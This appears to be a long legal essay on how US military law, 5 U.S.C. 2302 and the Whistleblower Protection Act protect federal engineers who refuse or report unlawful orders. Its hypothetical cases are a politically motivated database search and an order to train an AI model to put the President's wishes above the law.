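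Pardons have mattered more since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts. If a president gave Order A, prosecutors might be able to charge only the staff who carried it out, and the president could pardon them.

A pardon would still leave some risk. It doesn't prevent a state prosecution or a private lawsuit, although a federal employee could answer state charges by arguing that federal law authorised what she did. Someone who can no longer face federal charges may also lose the right to stay silent about the crime, so a pardoned engineer could become a useful witness against others.

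### Both orders, in and out of uniform

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four current and former AI executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research there. They serve part-time as advisers. Military law generally applies to reservists only while they are on duty, so it wouldn't have covered Weil's work at OpenAI. Full-time engineers in uniform would be subject to it all the time and could face a court-martial for refusing an order.

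A service member who received the whole of Order A, with its purpose stated, should refuse it, because it orders several crimes and a person of ordinary sense would recognise that spying on the President's opponents is illegal. A civilian given the same order would also have to refuse, or she would be committing those crimes herself. But neither is likely to receive the order in that form. Someone whose only task is to join two databases has a defence if she obeys and, if she is in uniform, takes a serious risk by refusing.

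The Army has done something similar to Order A. In the late 1960s its intelligence branch kept files on thousands of civilians who had only taken part in protests, and stored some of the files on computers. Much of the work was attending meetings and clipping newspapers, which few soldiers would recognise as unlawful. Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain, made the programme public in 1970 by describing it in a magazine.

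Order B, the instruction to train a model to put the President's wishes above the law, doesn't direct anyone to commit a crime, so neither service members nor civilians have a duty to refuse it. A military court would infer that the order was lawful, and a service member who refused could go to prison however good her reasons were, while a civilian would risk only her job.

### Why the military test suits this work badly

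The test of manifest illegality comes from cases about killing. In 1958 an Israeli court convicted border policemen who had shot villagers returning home after a curfew they hadn't heard about. The judge wrote that a manifestly illegal order has a black flag flying above it. A soldier at My Lai could see that the villagers were unarmed, and he needed no legal training to know he shouldn't shoot them.

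The database query that retrieves a man's travel records is the same whether he is a suspect named in a warrant or a journalist whom the President dislikes. A missing warrant or an improper purpose makes the search illegal, but the engineer who runs the query cannot tell from it whether either applies. If several people divide the work, each may have a defence even if the whole project is plainly criminal.

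Under Rule 916(d), guilt can also depend on what the accused actually knew, so an engineer who has studied the privacy statutes could be guilty where a less informed colleague would not be. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is difficult to prove, so staff would still have some reason not to ask what a project is for.

Training runs fit the test even less well, because the harm comes later and depends on how somebody uses the model. Howard Levy, the doctor in *Parker v. Levy*, had also refused to train Special Forces medics, whom he expected to misuse what he taught them. The officer presiding at his 1967 trial let him present evidence of war crimes, but ruled that the order to train the medics was not illegal just because they might later commit such crimes. The court-martial sentenced Levy to three years. Levy could at least point to things that Special Forces soldiers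 were said to have done in Vietnam, whereas an engineer who refused Order B would be relying on what an unfinished model might do.

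## When civilian employees are protected for refusing

Since 1989, Congress has limited when an agency may fire a civilian employee for refusing an order. Under 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D), managers may not punish an employee for refusing an order "that would require the individual to violate a law, rule, or regulation". Punishment includes firing, transfers, poor performance ratings, pay decisions, orders to undergo psychiatric testing and any other significant change in duties, as well as threats of any of these. A manager who moved an engineer to dull work because she had refused to run an illegal query would be breaking the law.

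The clause covers the same jobs as the rest of section 2302, so it leaves out most intelligence agencies and staff whose jobs involve making policy. But unlike most of the section, it also covers government corporations. If Congress nationalised an AI company and ran it as a government corporation, its engineers would probably have a right to refuse unlawful orders even if they lacked most other civil service protections.

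### From "obey now, grieve later" to a right to refuse

Before 1989 federal employees could not refuse an order even if they believed it was unlawful. They had to carry it out and challenge it afterwards, a rule that lawyers call "obey now, grieve later". According to FEDweek, a publication for federal staff, the rule exists because the agency's work may suffer if the employee does nothing, and because the employee may be wrong.

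When Congress considered a right to refuse in 1987, managers' groups objected. The president of the Senior Executives Association told a House subcommittee that staff should obey first and complain later, except in life-threatening situations. Congress settled on a narrow right. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protected employees who refused an order that would require them to violate "a law". The explanation given to the House described this right as a balance between citizens' right to a law-abiding government and managers' wish to prevent insubordination.

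Few employees used the new right, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Follow the Rules Act* (2017). The right's limits became clear in the case of Timothy Rainey, a State Department official who oversaw a contractor on a training programme in Africa. Rainey said that in 2013 his supervisor ordered him to tell the contractor to rehire a subcontractor it had dismissed. He refused because he believed the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for buying goods and services, did not allow him to interfere. He alleged that the department then took away his contract duties and gave him a poor rating.

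OSC closed his complaint without acting, so Rainey went to the MSPB, where an administrative judge agreed to hear the case. Before the second day of the hearing, the Supreme Court decided *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*, ruling for an air marshal whom the government had fired for telling a reporter about security cuts. The 1989 Act does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", and the Court held that "law" there meant a statute, because otherwise an agency could silence its staff by writing a regulation. The judge in Rainey's case applied the same definition to the right to refuse, where it narrowed employees' protection instead of widening it. Rainey had refused to break a regulation, which did not count as "a law" under that definition, so he had no case.

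The Merit Systems Protection Board upheld that ruling in *Rainey v. Department of State* (2015). Rainey appealed to the Federal Circuit, which reviews most of the Board's decisions, and lost again. In *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016), the court noted that Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" only eight lines above "a law" and presumably meant the two phrases to differ. The judges accepted that Rainey's policy arguments had some force, but left it to Congress to change the statute.

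Congress did so a year later in the Follow the Rules Act, which President Trump signed on 14 June 2017. The act added the words "rule, or regulation" to the clause. The Congressional Budget Office expected few extra cases and put the cost at less than $500,000 a year.

The new wording did not help people whose agencies had already punished them. Arthur Fisher, a Bureau of Indian Affairs official in Oregon, lost his job in December 2015 when the bureau closed his office. He argued, among other things, that the bureau was retaliating because he had refused an order that broke its regulations on tribal elections. In *Fisher v. Department of the Interior* (2023), the Merit Systems Protection Board held that the 2017 Act does not apply to earlier events. The House committee had presented the bill as a clarification of what Congress always meant, but the Board gave more weight to the Act's preamble,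 which describes its purpose as "to extend certain protections".

### What still falls outside the clause

The 2017 wording, "law, rule, or regulation", may not cover court orders. Rainey had argued that "a law" was broad enough to include them but that "law, rule, or regulation" was not. The Federal Circuit thought it unlikely that a court order was "a law", and Congress then adopted the phrase Rainey had considered too narrow. If it doesn't cover court orders, an employee whose manager tells her to defy a judge would have to rely on the contempt statute, which makes it a crime to disobey a federal court's lawful order.

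It is also unclear whether employees are protected for refusing an order that violates the Constitution, because the judges wrote that "law" on its own refers only to statutes. They were not considering a constitutional violation, and another court might read the word more broadly. Still, an engineer who refuses an order because it violates the First Amendment would be wise to name a statute as well, such as the one that makes it a crime for officials to deprive people of their constitutional rights.

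Internal policies are likely to matter more at an AI developer, because its rules on testing a model before release, or on who may copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), would probably be in handbooks and memos rather than published regulations. Rainey also cited the State Department's training course for officials in his role, and that did not help him either. Some internal policies might count as a "rule" under the 2017 wording, but an engineer who refused to skip a safety test because of a handbook would take a considerable risk. A published regulation would give her a stronger claim to protection, at least until the agency repealed it.

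### What an employee has to prove

An employee in a covered position has to show that:

- a superior gave her an order
- she refused it
- obeying would have required her to violate a law, rule or regulation
- her refusal contributed to a personnel action against her.

Even then the agency can win if it has strong evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway.

Vaughn Standley, an engineer in the Energy Department's office for detecting nuclear explosions, failed to meet the third requirement. His supervisor was considering ending the funding for a satellite sensor, and Standley claimed he had refused to take part in the plan. He cited a 2008 statute that requires the Secretary of Defense to maintain the country's ability to detect nuclear explosions from space.

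The judges in the Federal Circuit's *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017) called this a policy dispute. The duty belonged to the Secretary of Defense, and the Energy Department's staff could not violate it. The statute did not require any particular sensor either, and the government would break it only if its overall ability to detect explosions fell below the 2008 level. (Standley's refusal was also hard to find in the record. When his supervisor first mentioned cutting the money, he had replied, "Understood. We will stop when you decide.")

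### When the employee is wrong about the law

An employee who reports wrongdoing needs only a reasonable belief about the law, even if it turns out to be mistaken. Calvin Turner, who ran a finance centre at the Agriculture Department, objected when his superiors pressed him to sign a $5.9 million agreement for services that he expected to cost $10.2 million. He wrote in an email that he was being "pressured to do something illegal". In *Turner v. Department of Agriculture* (2023), the Merit Systems Protection Board held that a disinterested observer could have agreed with him, so he did not have to prove that the agreement was illegal.

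The refusal clause covers orders that "would require" a violation and does not include the words "reasonably believes." In *Fisher*, the Merit Systems Protection Board seems to have applied that wording literally. Fisher also claimed he had refused an order that would have required him to violate a statute. The order was apparently to stay out of the election and defer to the tribe's lawyers. The Board found that nothing in the statute stopped an official from deferring to the tribe, and it rejected the claim without asking whether Fisher's reading had been reasonable.

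The Federal Circuit applied a more lenient test in *Standley*, considering the employee's refusal together with his disclosures and asking what a disinterested observer could reasonably believe. He still lost, and later panels need not follow the opinion because it is nonprecedential.

Neither body appears to have directly settled the question in a binding decision. The wording and *Fisher* both favour the stricter reading, so an engineer should assume that the law protects her refusal only if the order was unlawful. One reason for the stricter reading is that staff could otherwise halt any project whose legality was debatable. But the employee then has to predict, usually within days and without all the facts, what a judge will decide years later.

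### What remains of "obey now, grieve later"

The House committee called the 1989 clause an "explicit rejection" of the old rule. In practice, employees must still obey lawful orders, even foolish ones, and they refuse at their own risk if they only doubt that an order is lawful.

Kenneth Pedeleose, an industrial engineer, monitored a Lockheed Martin plant for the Defense Department. He had reported safety problems with a transport aircraft to the department's inspector general. In 2005 he warned a colleague that managers planned to fire her, and she applied to retire. The commander assured her this wasn't true and appointed an investigator to find out who was spreading rumours. Pedeleose doubted that the inquiry was legal, so he refused to answer the investigator's questions, even after the commander ordered him in writing to cooperate. His agency suspended him for 30 days.

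In 2007 the Board made an exception to the rule and overturned his suspension, partly because the investigation concerned only rumours, not serious misconduct, and the agency had not told him that it had coordinated its inquiry with the inspector general. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, asked for a review, and in 2009 the Board reinstated the suspension. It concluded that an agency does not have to show harm and that the new exception was so broad it would effectively eliminate the rule, according to *‘Obey Now, Grieve Later’ Rule*, an account by the law firm Gilbert Employment Law.

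In *Pedeleose v. Department of Defense* (2009), the Federal Circuit upheld the suspension of an employee who had refused to cooperate with an investigation. The court found that he had only an "unsupported subjective belief" that the investigation was illegal, and that he could hardly judge its legality without hearing any of the questions. The inspector general had also told him to cooperate. His earlier reports of wrongdoing did not protect him, because the agency showed that it would have suspended him anyway. An engineer who has reported a project to an inspector general therefore can't stop working on it just because an investigation is under way.

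The old exceptions still apply to orders that would put the employee in danger or cause irreparable harm, though the Board has generally interpreted this as harm to the employee rather than to the public. An agency that charges someone with insubordination also has to show that the order was "entitled to be obeyed", a requirement that the House committee traced to a 1991 Board decision. This gives an engineer who refused an unlawful order a second defence.

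### Refusing and obstructing

Section 2302(b)(9)(D) protects an employee who refuses to do something herself, but it gives her no authority over anyone else's work. If an engineer refuses to search the records of the President's opponents, the section does not protect her for then deleting a colleague's script, locking the system so that nobody can run the search, or erasing the model.

Her agency could fire her for any of those acts, and prosecutors could charge her with a crime. Wilfully damaging government property carries up to ten years in prison if the damage exceeds $1,000. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also punishes intentionally damaging a computer system without authorisation, and damage includes making data or a system unavailable. The engineer's legitimate access would not help her much. Michael Thomas, an IT administrator at a Texas software company, deleted files and disabled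 backups before he quit in 2011. He argued that deleting files was part of his job, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017.

Refusing to hand over a password can be a crime too. In 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his superiors the passwords to the city's network because he didn't think they were competent to have them. The network kept running, but no one else could administer it until he gave the mayor the passwords from jail. A jury convicted him under a California computer crime law, and the judge sentenced him to four years.

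The safest way for an engineer to refuse is to say openly that she will not do the task, explain which law it would break, and leave the code and access in place for her replacement. She may not have to train the replacement. Someone who knowingly helps another person commit a federal crime is guilty of it too, so if she knows the task is criminal, she can also refuse an order to explain how to do it.

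### Relief after the punishment

An agency can fire an employee on the day she refuses, and winning her job back may take years. Fisher lost his job in 2015 and did not receive the Board's decision until 2023, partly because the Board had too few members to decide cases between 2017 and 2022.

The Justice Department fired its pardon attorney, Liz Oyer, in March 2025. She says it did so because she would not recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's gun rights, which he had lost after a domestic violence conviction. Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, denies knowing about the Gibson request when he fired her and says the reasons included her advice on commuting death sentences. Oyer sued in September 2026 because the Merit Systems Protection Board had left her complaint in "prolonged limbo", according to Boston 25 News' *Justice Department pardon lawyer who says she was fired*. She calls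 the Board "a dead end", Wagner (2026) reports in *Former pardon atty calls MSPB 'a dead end,' sues for reinstatement*.

Her refusal might not qualify under section 2302(b)(9)(D) in any case, because she objected on public safety grounds and this kind of recommendation involves considerable discretion. Her lawsuit relies instead on the general protections for career employees and on the First Amendment.

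### Erez Reuveni

Erez Reuveni was a Justice Department immigration lawyer when the administration began deporting Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. He alleges that on 14 March 2025 Emil Bove, then a senior official in the department, told staff that they might have to consider ignoring court orders. Bove, who is now an appeals court judge, denies the allegations. On 15 March Judge James Boasberg ordered the government to stop the deportations, but planes carrying deportees went on to El Salvador.

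The department fired Reuveni in April, after a different case in which he admitted in court that the government had deported another man, Kilmar Abrego Garcia, by mistake. According to Reuveni's complaint, he then refused to sign a brief calling Abrego Garcia a terrorist, because neither the evidence nor the law supported that claim. The department said it fired him for insubordination, according to NOTUS's *Two Trump Appellate Judges Halt Court’s Criminal Inquiry Into Defiant DOJ Officials*.

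Reuveni had a better basis for refusing than most civil servants because he was a lawyer. Federal law requires the Justice Department's lawyers to follow state ethics rules, which forbid false statements to a court. An engineer might belong to a professional body with a code of ethics, but breaking the code is not illegal.

Reuveni took his complaint to Congress and to the department's inspector general. In January 2026 the inspector general's office declined to investigate, citing pending litigation, and referred him to the Office of Professional Responsibility, which handles misconduct by the department's lawyers. His lawyers wrote to the judiciary committees in March that Blanche had removed that office's chief and that it had fewer than three dozen employees, compared with more than 400 at the inspector general's (Polantz 2026, *DOJ whistleblower complains to Congress that internal watchdog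 isn’t doing its job*). The department denies retaliating against Reuveni and says there is no legitimate basis for an investigation. There appears to be no public ruling on whether his firing was lawful.

Boasberg planned to question Reuveni in an inquiry into whether officials had committed contempt of court, according to All Rise News. An appeals court paused the inquiry in December 2025 and voted two to one on 14 April 2026 to order an end to it. Judge Neomi Rao wrote that Boasberg's order "did not clearly and specifically bar" the transfer of the prisoners to El Salvador, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court shuts down Boasberg contempt inquiry into Trump administration*. An article in Just Security calls the transfer a clear violation of the order.

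The disagreement shows how much an employee risks by refusing. If an official had refused to hand over the prisoners because she believed it would defy the judge, many lawyers would have agreed with her. But if the Board required her to prove that the handover was unlawful, her agency could have cited Rao's opinion, written more than a year later, as evidence that it wasn't. If she had only reported the handover, a reasonable belief that it was unlawful would probably have been enough to protect her.

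### Order A and Order B

Order A, the search for the President's political opponents, is the kind of order the clause was written for, at least if a manager states its purpose. An engineer could cite the Privacy Act and, if the search used tax returns, the law that keeps them confidential. Since 2017 she has also been able to cite agency regulations on who may see which records, which are often more specific than the statutes. She would have a good chance of eventually winning her case, although a Justice Department opinion clearing the search would make that harder, and a colleague could finish the search before the case was decided.

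If an engineer is told only to link two databases and the link is illegal, the clause protects her even if she refused on little more than a suspicion. But she has to prove that the link is illegal, and the agency has the evidence. If the agency had a valid law-enforcement reason for the link, she has disobeyed a lawful order. She would do better to ask about the legal authority first, and to report the link if she gets no answer.

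The clause gives employees almost no protection for refusing Order B, the instruction to train a model to put the President's wishes above the law. The agency would argue, much as the Energy Department did against Standley, that the model's priorities are a policy choice and that someone else would be committing any violation, so "obey now, grieve later" would apply.

That rule makes sense when someone can put things right afterwards, for example by reversing a transfer or correcting a payment. By the time anyone ruled on a grievance about Order B, the agency could have trained the model and installed it in a dozen departments. An engineer unwilling to help could resign or ask for other work, which her manager would be free to deny.

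## Reporting misuse under the Whistleblower Protection Act

A civil servant who can't safely refuse an order may still be able to report it. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which Congress strengthened in 2012, forbids agencies to punish an employee for making a protected disclosure. This protection is much broader than the right to refuse. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) and the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) enforce the Act. President Trump removed officials from both in 2025, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder for Congress to stop a president from removing such officials.

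### What employees can report

Section 2302(b)(8) of Title 5 protects an employee who discloses information that she reasonably believes is evidence of:

- a breach of a law, rule or regulation
- mismanagement or wasted public money, if it is "gross"
- officials abusing their authority
- a danger to public health or safety that is both substantial and specific.

In 2012 Congress also protected staff who report censorship of research, analysis or technical information, if the censorship involves or leads to something on this list. An engineer might rely on this if her managers deleted a safety report's finding that a model gives useful advice on making nerve agents.

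The MSPB and the courts have defined the Act's vaguer terms. An official abuses his authority if he uses it arbitrarily in a way that harms someone's rights or benefits himself or people he favours. When someone reports a danger to the public, they consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be, so a speculative danger usually doesn't qualify.

The employee's belief has to pass the "disinterested observer" test described earlier. The 2012 amendments overturned several court rulings that had narrowed the Act, so she is now protected even if she complained only to the manager responsible, if someone else had already reported the problem, or if she acted partly out of spite.

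### Secrets and the press

An employee can give unclassified information to anyone, including a journalist, unless a statute specifically prohibits its disclosure. The leading case is *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), which involved an air marshal.

In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration warned its air marshals about a possible hijacking plot. Days later it cancelled missions that required an overnight stay, to save money on hotels. Robert MacLean, a marshal, complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office. When neither complaint changed the decision, he told a reporter. Members of Congress protested and the agency restored the missions. When it learned in 2006 that MacLean was the source, it fired him for breaking its regulations on "sensitive security information".

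The Supreme Court decided that only a statute could take away MacLean's protection. The government's remaining argument was that the statute telling the agency to write the regulations prohibited his disclosure. The Court found that this statute did not itself prohibit anything, because it left the agency to decide what to keep secret. Chief Justice Roberts took the government's safety concerns seriously, but wrote that Congress or the President would have to address them, and that the President could do so by executive order. MacLean got his job back later that year, nine years after losing it.

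A government AI developer could not remove its staff's protection under the Act by declaring test results confidential in a handbook. An agency also cannot enforce a nondisclosure agreement that omits a statement preserving whistleblower rights. But a president could sign an executive order requiring staff to keep information about the model secret "in the interest of national defense", and the Act would then no longer protect an engineer who gave that information to a newspaper.

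An employee can give classified information to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an inspector general or an official designated by her agency head. Since 2019 the Act has also protected disclosing classified information to Congress, as long as the agency that classified it is not an intelligence agency and the disclosure doesn't reveal intelligence sources or methods. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of the law, but an employee who suspects that they have done so still can't treat the information as public.

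### Which employers and staff the Act covers

The Act applies to the covered positions described earlier in most executive agencies. Like the right to refuse, it extends to government corporations. The staff would have to be federal employees, however, and an AI company's staff would not usually become federal employees if the government only bought some of the company's shares.

Section 2302 does not cover the FBI or the intelligence agencies mentioned earlier. The President can also exclude any agency, or unit of an agency, whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but must do so before the agency takes action against the employee. A developer whose model mostly analysed intercepted messages might fit that description, while one that served the whole government would not. Staff in Schedule Policy/Career depend on their own agency to enforce the rules against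 retaliation.

### A retaliation claim, step by step

Suppose an engineer tells her agency's inspector general that her team is feeding tax records into a model without authority. Three months later her manager moves her to a job with no access to the model.

She first files a complaint with OSC, whose lawyers decide whether to investigate. They can offer mediation, negotiate with the agency, or ask the MSPB to suspend the transfer while they investigate. If they find retaliation and the agency won't correct it, OSC can bring the case to the MSPB.

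If 120 days pass without OSC telling her that it will seek a remedy, she can appeal to the MSPB herself. She can also appeal if OSC closes the case, but then she normally has only about 60 days. Lawyers call this appeal an individual right of action. The MSPB then considers only whether the agency punished her for protected activity, not whether the transfer was sensible.

Employees with full appeal rights can appeal a firing, a demotion or a suspension of more than 14 days directly to the MSPB and claim that it was retaliation. Most staff of a new developer would lack those rights at first and would have to go through OSC. In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), MSPB judges dismissed 3,498 of the 3,535 probationary employees' appeals they decided, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026).

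At the hearing, the employee has to prove that she made a protected disclosure, that the agency took or threatened a personnel action against her, and that the disclosure was a contributing factor in that action, though not necessarily the main reason. She can usually prove the last point by showing that the manager knew about her report and acted soon afterwards. Three months is easily soon enough.

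The agency can still win if it shows by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have transferred her anyway. This is a heavier burden than hers, since she only has to show that her account is more likely than not true. The judge considers how good the agency's stated reasons are, how strong a motive the officials had to retaliate, and how the agency treats similar employees who haven't reported anything.

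Either side can ask the full Board to review the judge's decision. The employee can then go to the Federal Circuit or, under a change that Congress made permanent in 2018, to another federal appeals court. The process takes years. In *Winfield v. Navy*, the Federal Circuit ruled in 2025 on an appeal that a Navy employee had filed with the MSPB in August 2022, after OSC closed his complaint.

Security clearances leave a serious gap in the Act's protection, since many jobs at a government AI developer would require one. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board cannot review the merits of a decision to deny or revoke a clearance. If an agency revokes an engineer's clearance and then fires her for not having one, the judge may refuse to consider her retaliation claim. The Office of Special Counsel can still negotiate with the agency. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional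 Budget Justification* describes a recent case in which a chief financial officer complained to Congress and an inspector general. The agency suspended the officer's clearance, later ended the officer's employment, and settled for $600,000.

### How often employees win

The table shows what happened to complaints of prohibited personnel practices, which include nepotism and discrimination as well as whistleblower retaliation. The figures come from the Office of Special Counsel, except for the percentages, which are the number of cases with a favourable outcome divided by the number of complaints closed in the same year.

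| Fiscal year | New complaints | Complaints closed | Cases with a favourable outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,304 | 2,390 | 295 | 12% |
| 2022 | 2,287 | 2,382 | 310 | 13% |
| 2023 | 3,101 | 2,879 | 289 | 10% |
| 2024 | 4,017 | 3,768 | 318 | 8% |
| 2025 | 6,572 | 6,210 | 295 | 5% |

The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) helps about 300 people a year, however many apply. The falling share of applicants it helps doesn't prove that a good case has become harder to win. Many of the 2025 complaints came from the mass layoffs, and some of those were probably weak. But OSC ended that year with slightly fewer staff than it started with and still closed 89% of complaints within 240 days, so its lawyers can't have spent long on most of them.

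Whistleblower retaliation accounted for 219 of the 295 successful cases in 2025. Nearly all successes are negotiated settlements. In the five years the table covers, OSC asked the MSPB only once to order a remedy.

People who go on to the MSPB alone do worse. Its judges decided 512 individual appeals in fiscal 2025. They dismissed 330, the parties settled 88, and the judges ruled on the merits of the other 94. Judges also ruled on the merits for 57 employees who had appealed directly and claimed retaliation for whistleblowing, and found retaliation in none of those cases, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Annual Performance Report for FY 2025* (2026). In 25 of the 57, they accepted that the agency would have taken the same action without the whistleblowing. They also ordered no remedy in the 35 rulings on appeals that involved related claims, a category that includes punishment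 for refusing an unlawful order. These rulings may leave out the strongest cases, which may settle before a judge rules.

### Getting the misuse investigated

Under section 1213 of Title 5, OSC also accepts evidence of the kinds of wrongdoing listed above from any federal employee, former employee or applicant, even if nobody has punished them. OSC has 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the wrongdoing occurred. If there is, it refers the disclosure to the head of the agency, who must investigate and report back. The whistleblower can comment on the report, and OSC then sends it to the President and the responsible committees of Congress.

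OSC doesn't investigate the wrongdoing itself and can't order anyone to stop it. In fiscal 2025 it received 2,535 disclosures, closed 2,609 and referred 23 to agency heads, less than 1% of those it closed. It sent 49 agency reports to the President and Congress that year. Agencies had substantiated the allegations at least partly in 30 cases and rejected them in 17.

A referral can achieve a lot when the head of the agency isn't to blame. Employees of the Mine Safety and Health Administration disclosed that colleagues had classified working mines in US Pacific territories as abandoned, which spared the mines from inspection, and the investigation confirmed it. OSC can also send back a poor report. In *Testimony of Charles N. Baldis* (2026), the nominee to head OSC described a disclosure that the Education Department had violated a court injunction on its guidance about sex discrimination.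 The department at first found nothing, but after OSC asked for more, it confirmed deliberate violations and obstruction by its former leaders.

### Two technical whistleblowers

In 2025 two government technologists made disclosures about staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team Elon Musk led at the time of the first disclosure. Both disclosures concerned access to databases, as a report about Order A would.

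Daniel Berulis worked on the computer systems of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. In April 2025 he told Congress and OSC that DOGE staff had received accounts with almost unlimited access and had asked that nobody log what they did. He said he then saw roughly 10 gigabytes of data leave the network, apparently from the system that holds confidential case files. He also reported that, minutes after a new DOGE account was created, someone with a Russian internet address tried to log in to it with the correct password. His lawyer said someone had taped a threatening note to Berulis's door, with photographs, apparently taken by a drone, of him walking his dog.

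The labor board said that DOGE had not had access to its systems and that it had looked into Berulis's concerns and found no breach. A senior House Democrat asked two inspectors general to investigate. No published finding appears to settle what left the network or who took it. Berulis had documents and logs, and a disinterested observer could have reached his conclusion, so his report was probably a protected disclosure even if the data turns out to have an innocent explanation.

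In August 2025 Charles Borges, the chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, disclosed to OSC and to Congress that DOGE staff had copied a database with the personal details of more than 300 million people to a cloud server without independent security controls. The Supreme Court had allowed DOGE staff to see the agency's records while a lawsuit continued, so his complaint concerned how they stored the data. The agency replied that the data was stored in a secure environment walled off from the internet, and that it knew of no breach.

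Borges resigned three days after his disclosure became public. He called the resignation involuntary, saying the agency had made it impossible for him to do his job lawfully and ethically. If an employee leaves voluntarily, there is usually no personnel action for the MSPB to reverse.

In January 2026, five months after Borges's disclosure, the Justice Department corrected what it had told a court about the agency in a lawsuit that other people had brought. It acknowledged that DOGE staff there had shared data through an outside server that the agency hadn't approved, and that one of them had signed an agreement about voter data with a political group that wanted to overturn election results. The filing made Borges's concern about weak controls more credible, but it didn't show that anyone had stolen the copy he reported.

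### Who runs the enforcers now

By statute, the Special Counsel serves for five years, and the President may remove him only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 7 February 2025 the White House fired Special Counsel Hampton Dellinger, a Biden appointee, without giving a reason. A judge reinstated him within days. In his remaining weeks in office, he persuaded the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) to suspend the firing of thousands of probationary employees. An appeals court allowed his removal in early March, and he dropped the case.

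Trump's first choice to replace him, Paul Ingrassia, withdrew in October 2025 because, he wrote, he did "not have enough Republican votes", as quoted in Roll Call's *Paul Ingrassia withdraws from hearing to lead watchdog office* (2025). In May 2026 the President nominated Charles Baldis, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Nominates Baldis to Replace Fired US Special Counsel* (2026). Baldis had been running OSC day to day since April 2025 on behalf of its acting head, Jamieson Greer, who was also the US Trade Representative. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved him by 7 votes to 5 on 22 July, according to its *Committee Record* (2026). The full Senate confirmed him in a batch of nominees by 51 votes to 47, according to FedManager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies*. OSC announced his confirmation on 7 August in *Senate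 Confirms Charles Baldis as Special Counsel of OSC* (2026).

The MSPB should have three members, at most two of them from one party, and it needs two to decide a case. Trump fired Cathy Harris, a Democrat, and from April to late October 2025 only one member remained. About 1,000 cases were waiting for a Board decision at the end of September. Judges received 20,335 new appeals that fiscal year, four times the usual number. The Board now has two members, Henry Kerner and James Woodruff, both Republicans. Woodruff became chairman in August 2026. FedManager reported that the third seat was still vacant.

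With only two members, the Board can't decide a case if either withdraws from it. In about 40% of workers' appeals of a judge's decision, a member withdrew and the decision stood by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026). Kerner had withdrawn more than 100 times by April 2026, nearly always from whistleblower retaliation cases, because he used to head OSC and may have dealt with the same complaints there. The MSPB's spokesman said many of the cases came from the backlog and the rate wasn't typical. But while the third seat is vacant, a whistleblower whose complaint OSC handled under Kerner has little chance of a Board ruling.

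### Presidential control and accountability

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Trump could fire Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without cause. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so people who use that power have to answer to him. The Court overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect the members of such commissions.

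OSC investigates and prosecutes on the government's behalf, so the ruling very probably covers its head. The MSPB's status is less clear because it works like a court, and the majority left open whether Congress can protect judges on tribunals outside the regular judiciary from removal. The Court had already let Trump remove MSPB members in an emergency docket decision, according to the ABA Journal. Harris was still fighting her dismissal when the ruling came, and an employment lawyer told HR Dive that challenges like hers now seemed likely to fail.

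The case for presidential control is that someone must be accountable when enforcers do their job badly. A Special Counsel could ignore deserving whistleblowers or hound managers who had done nothing wrong. If nobody can remove him, voters can't hold anyone responsible. Roberts also doubted that independent agencies are independent in practice, because officials who don't have to answer to the President often answer to members of Congress instead. Baldis compared OSC to an immune system, which harms the body if it is too weak or too aggressive.

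In The Regulatory Review's *No Independence?*, Dellinger argues that an OSC under the President's control is worse than none. He says it has done almost nothing about wrongdoing by the Trump administration, and he found no sign that it had referred any serious allegation of this kind for investigation. He also points out that his successors abandoned the probationary employees whose firings he had challenged. He would abolish the office, writing that taxpayers "should not have to pay for lapdogs". In the National Whistleblower Center's *Supreme Court’s Trump v. Slaughter Decision to Undermine Independence of Agencies* (2026), Stephen Kohn, whose organisation represents whistleblowers' interests, called the Slaughter ruling a "catastrophic blow" to their rights.

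Dellinger has an obvious grievance, and the figures don't suggest that OSC has stopped working, since it helped almost as many people in 2025 as in earlier years. His narrower complaint is harder to dismiss. Baldis gave the Senate six examples of successful disclosures, covering mines, prisoners' debts, surplus staff, pilots' medical certificates, veterans' refunds and the Education Department's former leaders. None of them concerned an instruction from the current White House. This doesn't prove that OSC avoids difficult cases, which take time and many of which stay confidential. But confidentiality also weakens the accountability argument, because voters can't punish a president for complaints that his appointee closed without their knowledge.

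### Reporting Order A

The Act clearly protects a report about Order A, the search for the President's political opponents. An engineer who had seen the whole order could report it as a violation of the Privacy Act and an abuse of authority. An engineer who knew only that she had to link two databases would need more than a suspicion, but if the order gave no legal basis and nobody would explain why, that might well be enough.

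She can tell a journalist about an unclassified order, but giving him the list could violate the Privacy Act, and giving him tax data would be a felony. An exception in the tax code lets her take tax data to the congressional tax committees if she believes it relates to misconduct.

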